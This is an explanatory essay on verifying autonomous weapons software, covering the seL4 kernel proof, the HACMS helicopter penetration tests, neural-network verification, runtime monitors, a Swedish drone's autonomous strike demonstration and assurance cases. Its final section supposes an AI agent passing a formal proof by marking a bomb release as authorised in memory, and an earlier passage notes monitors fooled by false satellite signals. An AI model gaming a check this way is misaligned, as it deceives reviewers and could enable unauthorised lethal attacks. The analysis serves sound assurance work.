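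A formal proof showed that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows, whatever inputs arrive. The kernel therefore can't crash or write past the end of a block of memory, an error attackers often exploit. Later proofs showed that one program can't read or change another's data without permission, and extended the result to the compiled machine code on some processors.

Verification also found 144 defects in the kernel's C code, beyond the 16 found through use before verification began in earnest.

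The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. Changes to the code also required substantial new proof work. In one case, altering less than 5 per cent of the code took about 17 per cent of the original proof effort. An army that changed a kernel every few months would have struggled to keep the proof up to date.

### The helicopter that testers could not take over

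DARPA tried this approach on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. One was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) reports that in 2013 a team of professional testers broke into the original version and gained enough control to crash it or send it wherever they liked.

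Engineers then rebuilt the software of the mission computer, which handles navigation and communications with the ground, on seL4. They did not prove all of it correct. They split it into compartments that the kernel kept isolated from one another, moved the most important functions into small separate components, and left the camera software running on ordinary Linux in its own compartment.

When the testers returned, they had six weeks, the source code and full control of the camera's compartment. They could crash that compartment but not break out of it. In February 2017, the helicopter flew a mission in Arizona with a safety pilot aboard. During the flight, malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew safely and the pilot never touched the controls.

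Six weeks without a break-in would be modest evidence by itself, since a hostile state could spend years. It is more convincing alongside the proof, which explains why the testers failed. The proof still depends on the hardware, and on engineers having set the permissions between compartments correctly. It also covers only part of a weapon's attack surface. If an intruder plants a false target at headquarters, the kernel will deliver it, because it arrives through a channel that the drone is supposed to accept.

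### What a proof can establish about a recogniser

Nobody can write a formula for "launcher truck" in terms of pixel brightness, so nobody can prove that a learned recogniser always identifies one. Researchers usually prove only that the label for a particular picture stays the same if every pixel changes by no more than a small amount.

In the earlier example, a picture scored 6.0 for launcher and 2.5 for bus, a lead of 3.5. Suppose this lead were a linear function of the pixel values, and the slopes, ignoring their signs, added up to 400. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, changing every pixel by one step can cut the lead by at most 400/255, or about 1.6, so the label is certain to stay "launcher". With three steps per pixel, the lead can fall by 4.7, so some altered picture will be labelled "bus".

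Real networks are harder to verify because they contain many artificial neurons that switch on or off as the picture changes. If 50 neurons could each be on or off, there can be 2<sup>50</sup> combinations, about a million billion. Verification programs calculate upper and lower limits for groups of combinations, and split a group only when its limits are too loose to settle the question.

These programs have improved greatly. A standard test in 2017 used aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights. In December 2025, Kaulen and colleagues reported on that year's international verification competition, in which eight teams worked on 25 sets of problems. These included image networks with a few million weights and one, VGG-16, with about 138 million. The image problems often allow changes of only one or two brightness steps, and some problems are still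 too hard for any program to solve within the time limit.

The recogniser on a cheap drone has a few million weights or so. YOLOv8 Nano, a popular one, has roughly three million. But it normally takes in a picture made up of 1.2 million numbers, 400 times as many as the 3,072 in the small pictures used in some verification benchmarks. It also has to find every object and draw a box around each, which complicates the property to prove.

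*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes one use outside a competition, on an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. Researchers verified properties of the networks that interpret its sonar images, and of parts of the control system around them.

None of this establishes that an object is a lawful target. If a recogniser labels a bus as a launcher, a proof of stability shows only that it will keep making the mistake when the light changes slightly. The proof also covers only the images somebody chose to check, and a camera produces about thirty new ones a second. The captured launcher in the earlier example was correctly identified as a launcher, but whether the munition could lawfully attack it depended on who was in the cab. In other cases it may depend on whether soldiers are surrendering or how many civilians live next door,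 and a photograph may not show any of these facts.

### A monitor and a fallback

Runtime assurance accepts that the complex software may be wrong. It combines three parts:

- a complex controller, which may contain a neural network, proposes each action
- a monitor predicts whether the system will stay within its safety limits if it carries out the action
- a simple fallback takes over if the prediction is bad

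It then doesn't matter how hard the complex controller is to verify, provided engineers can verify the other two parts and the switch between them.

Since 2014, US F-16 fighters have carried a runtime monitor that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot does nothing, the monitor rolls it upright and pulls up. The system has saved several pilots who had passed out or lost their bearings.

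The monitor has to trigger the fallback while it can still work. Suppose a munition cruises at 30 metres a second towards the edge of its search area, and its fallback is a turn banked at 45 degrees. The turn has a radius of *v*²/*g*, or about 92 metres. If the monitor and controls take half a second to react, the munition covers another 15 metres, and its position estimate may be off by 20 metres. The monitor must therefore start the turn at least 127 metres from the edge.

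Monitors have worked in civilian experiments. In one that Farrell and colleagues summarise, researchers wrote 20 requirements for a robotic arm meant to catch space debris, then inserted faults. The monitors detected injected faults both in simulation and on a physical arm, but the physical tests also revealed that some requirements that looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the hardware. Such experiments also provide little evidence about faults that nobody thought to insert. Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025), in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, cite earlier work concluding that software that diagnoses faults in flight adds a layer of safety but can't replace verification and certification.

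### The drone with a human-drawn map

A limit on where a weapon may attack is one of the easier rules for a monitor to enforce. In September 2026 several outlets reported that a Swedish drone had chosen its own target in a demonstration that January. According to InternetUA, it detected several objects on a test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the limits and started the mission, and a pilot with a working radio link stood by but did not intervene. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by a human. Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) describes a screen showing an identification score of 89 per cent, followed by an automatic release.

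The drone was autonomous under the US definition, even with a pilot standing by. The map recorded a decision people had made in advance about where an attack would be acceptable. On an empty test range, the map probably did more to protect people than the recogniser did.

The target-selection software came from a Swedish company, Scaleout Systems. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes in detail what was probably the same demonstration, although it names a different airframe and different target vehicles. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* links similar functions to ALMA, the drone in the press reports. The software detects objects, estimates their positions, ranks them with a weighted formula and steers the drone towards the highest-scoring one. If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and resumes the pursuit when the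 recogniser finds the target again.

The published accounts don't explain how the software enforced the map, or whether a separate monitor could have blocked an attack outside it. Such a monitor would need the target's position as well as the drone's, because a drone inside the boundary can attack something beyond it. Checking whether a point lies inside a boundary takes a few dozen lines of code, which engineers could realistically prove correct.

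The coordinates they feed into that code are harder to trust. Scaleout reports that its position estimates came within one or two metres of the true position once the software had combined many frames. But the drone has no sensor that measures distance directly, so it infers distance from an object's apparent size and the assumed size of that type of object. If the recogniser mistakes a six-metre van for a 12-metre launcher, the software will place it twice as far away as it is. A van outside the boundary could then appear to be inside. A monitor that used this estimate would repeat the recogniser's mistake, however carefully engineers had verified its code.

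False satellite signals could mislead a runtime monitor that relies on the same position data as the software it checks. A useful monitor therefore needs its own source of information, such as a separate distance sensor or a second way of working out where the drone is. That adds weight and cost, which matter on a drone meant to be cheap.

### What a weapon in flight can fall back on

The nuclear inspection robot that Abeywickrama and colleagues modelled has an easy fallback. It slows down if radiation passes one threshold, and stops and waits for somebody to fetch it if radiation passes a higher one. A drone for inspecting mines, also among the cases that Farrell and colleagues describe, retraces its path and lands at its starting point if it loses its signal.

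A fixed-wing munition can't hover, and troops may not want an armed one to come back. It can climb and resume the search, but only while it has power. It can crash at a spot the commander chose beforehand, if it can still reach that spot and nobody has moved there. It can also destroy itself in the air, which scatters fragments over whatever is below.

A runtime monitor has fewer options during a munition's final dive. Suppose the munition dives steeply at 50 metres a second and can pull out at four times the acceleration due to gravity. It needs about 89 metres to pull out, 64 for the curve and 25 for a half-second delay. In the last 1.8 seconds before impact, the monitor can no longer stop it from hitting something. The only remaining fallback is to keep the warhead from exploding, which would spare most bystanders but leave live explosive where someone could find it.

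Designers also have to decide which of the operator's commands the monitor may override. In its two cautious modes, the nuclear robot ignores its operator, so that nobody can drive it into danger. A weapon should ignore an operator's command to attack when a limit forbids it, but should always obey a command to abort, even though aborting in missile defence can let a missile through and kill people.

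Runtime monitors cannot detect many of the worst hazards. In a simulated warehouse that Farrell and colleagues describe, a monitor could check the distance between a moving robot and a worker. On a battlefield, the monitor has to find people before it can measure the distance to them. If it uses a learned recogniser for that, it will have the blind spots of such recognisers, and no camera can see a family behind a wall or show who is driving a truck.

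### Assurance cases

Proofs, tests and monitors each support a different part of the claim that a weapon is safe enough to use. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects them. Engineers usually draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Three branches for the bomb-dropping drone might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
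|---|---|---|
| It never releases a bomb without authorisation | Model checking and a proof of the release code | Headquarters authorises the right target |
| It attacks only inside its area | A proof of the boundary check, plus flight tests | Its position estimates are accurate |
| It rarely mistakes other vehicles for launchers | Tests on 500,000 recorded vehicles | The enemy hasn't changed its vehicles, and nobody has retrained the recogniser |

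The assumptions are often the most useful part, because a reviewer can ask who checked them.

An assurance case can go out of date without anyone noticing. Pixel Magazine reports that Scaleout aims to adapt its recognisers from desert to city within one day of operations, which would make the third row of the table out of date that same day. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a review that found people still maintain most assurance cases by hand, at high cost and with many errors.

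Their own study automates some of this work with a tool that rewrites the relevant part of the argument whenever a requirement or result in PRISM changes. They also propose monitors that would reopen a claim during use if confidence in it fell below a threshold, such as 0.95. So far they have built only the design stage and tried it on an illustrative scenario, not a working robot. Engineers still have to link results from the other verification tool by hand. The approach could help a weapons programme notice that its evidence no longer matches its software, but it can't supply the missing tests.

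*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) makes the more basic criticism that assurance cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer whose job is to show that a weapon is safe will search for reasons to think so. Hazard analysis has the opposite goal, to find out how the weapon could kill the wrong people.

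The strongest example of a safety case missing a fatal danger is that of the RAF's Nimrod XV230, a patrol aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared it had broadly assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and more than 30 per cent unclassified, and had missed the danger that led to the fire.

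Supporters of assurance cases can reply that the Nimrod safety case was a bad one, and that without it Haddon-Cave would have had more trouble finding where the reasoning failed. They have also changed the method, and newer versions require engineers to record and answer objections to each claim. This should work better if a separate team writes the objections and gets credit for the ones that stop a weapon from entering service.

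### When AI writes the proof

Formal proof used to be too expensive for most software. AI models have quickly changed this, because they can write long proofs and a small, trusted program can check every step. The program rejects any wrong step, so it doesn't matter whether a proof was written carelessly.

Mathematics provided an early demonstration that AI can speed up formal proof. In January 2024 Terence Tao and Alex Kontorovich set the challenge of writing a computer-checked proof of the strong prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes there are below a given number. Human experts had made partial progress after 18 months. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. announced that its AI agent, Gauss, had completed the proof in three weeks, with some guidance from experts. By comparison, seL4's proof took about 20 person-years. The two tasks are too different for a ratio to mean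 much, but the old estimates of how much work a proof takes are obsolete.

Software gives a better idea of what a weapons programme could expect. In February 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof checker Lean, reported that the AI model Claude had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean's language with little human guidance. Claude had also proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original. Two months later the researcher Kiran Gopinathan ran an automated search for inputs that would make the new program fail. The search found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the software the program needs in order to run, and a way to crash an unverified part of the program.

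That result is impressive, but risk remains where correct behaviour is hard to specify. Compression is unusually easy to specify, because its correct behaviour can be defined in one sentence. A weapon's release code might have a rule almost as simple, but its target recognition and prioritisation do not.

Suppose verifying a component takes ten person-years: seven for the proof, two for the requirements and one for checking assumptions about the hardware and surroundings. If AI reduces the effort of the proof by 95 per cent, the total falls to about 3.4 person-years, and the requirements account for 60 per cent of it. Verifying frequent changes, one of the main obstacles with seL4, also becomes easier when proofs take less effort. An agent can attempt to repair the proof overnight after each software update.

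An agent can also satisfy a formula in a way that misses the point. Under the rule G (released → authorised), it could add a line that marks the attack as authorised just before releasing the bomb. The proof would still pass, because the formula refers to a value in the computer's memory and not to the commander's decision that the value is supposed to record. Closing this gap requires a rule that the value can become true only after a genuine message arrives, and then someone has to work out what makes a message genuine. A person who reads only the checker's result will miss the problem, so reviewers need to read the formulas and every assumption, even if nobody reads the proof.

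The munition that killed the infantry in the captured launcher met all four of its requirements, so its software could have had a flawless proof. Engineers could add a fifth requirement, that no friendly soldier is in the launcher, but the software would need a way to detect friendly soldiers, which a proof can't provide.
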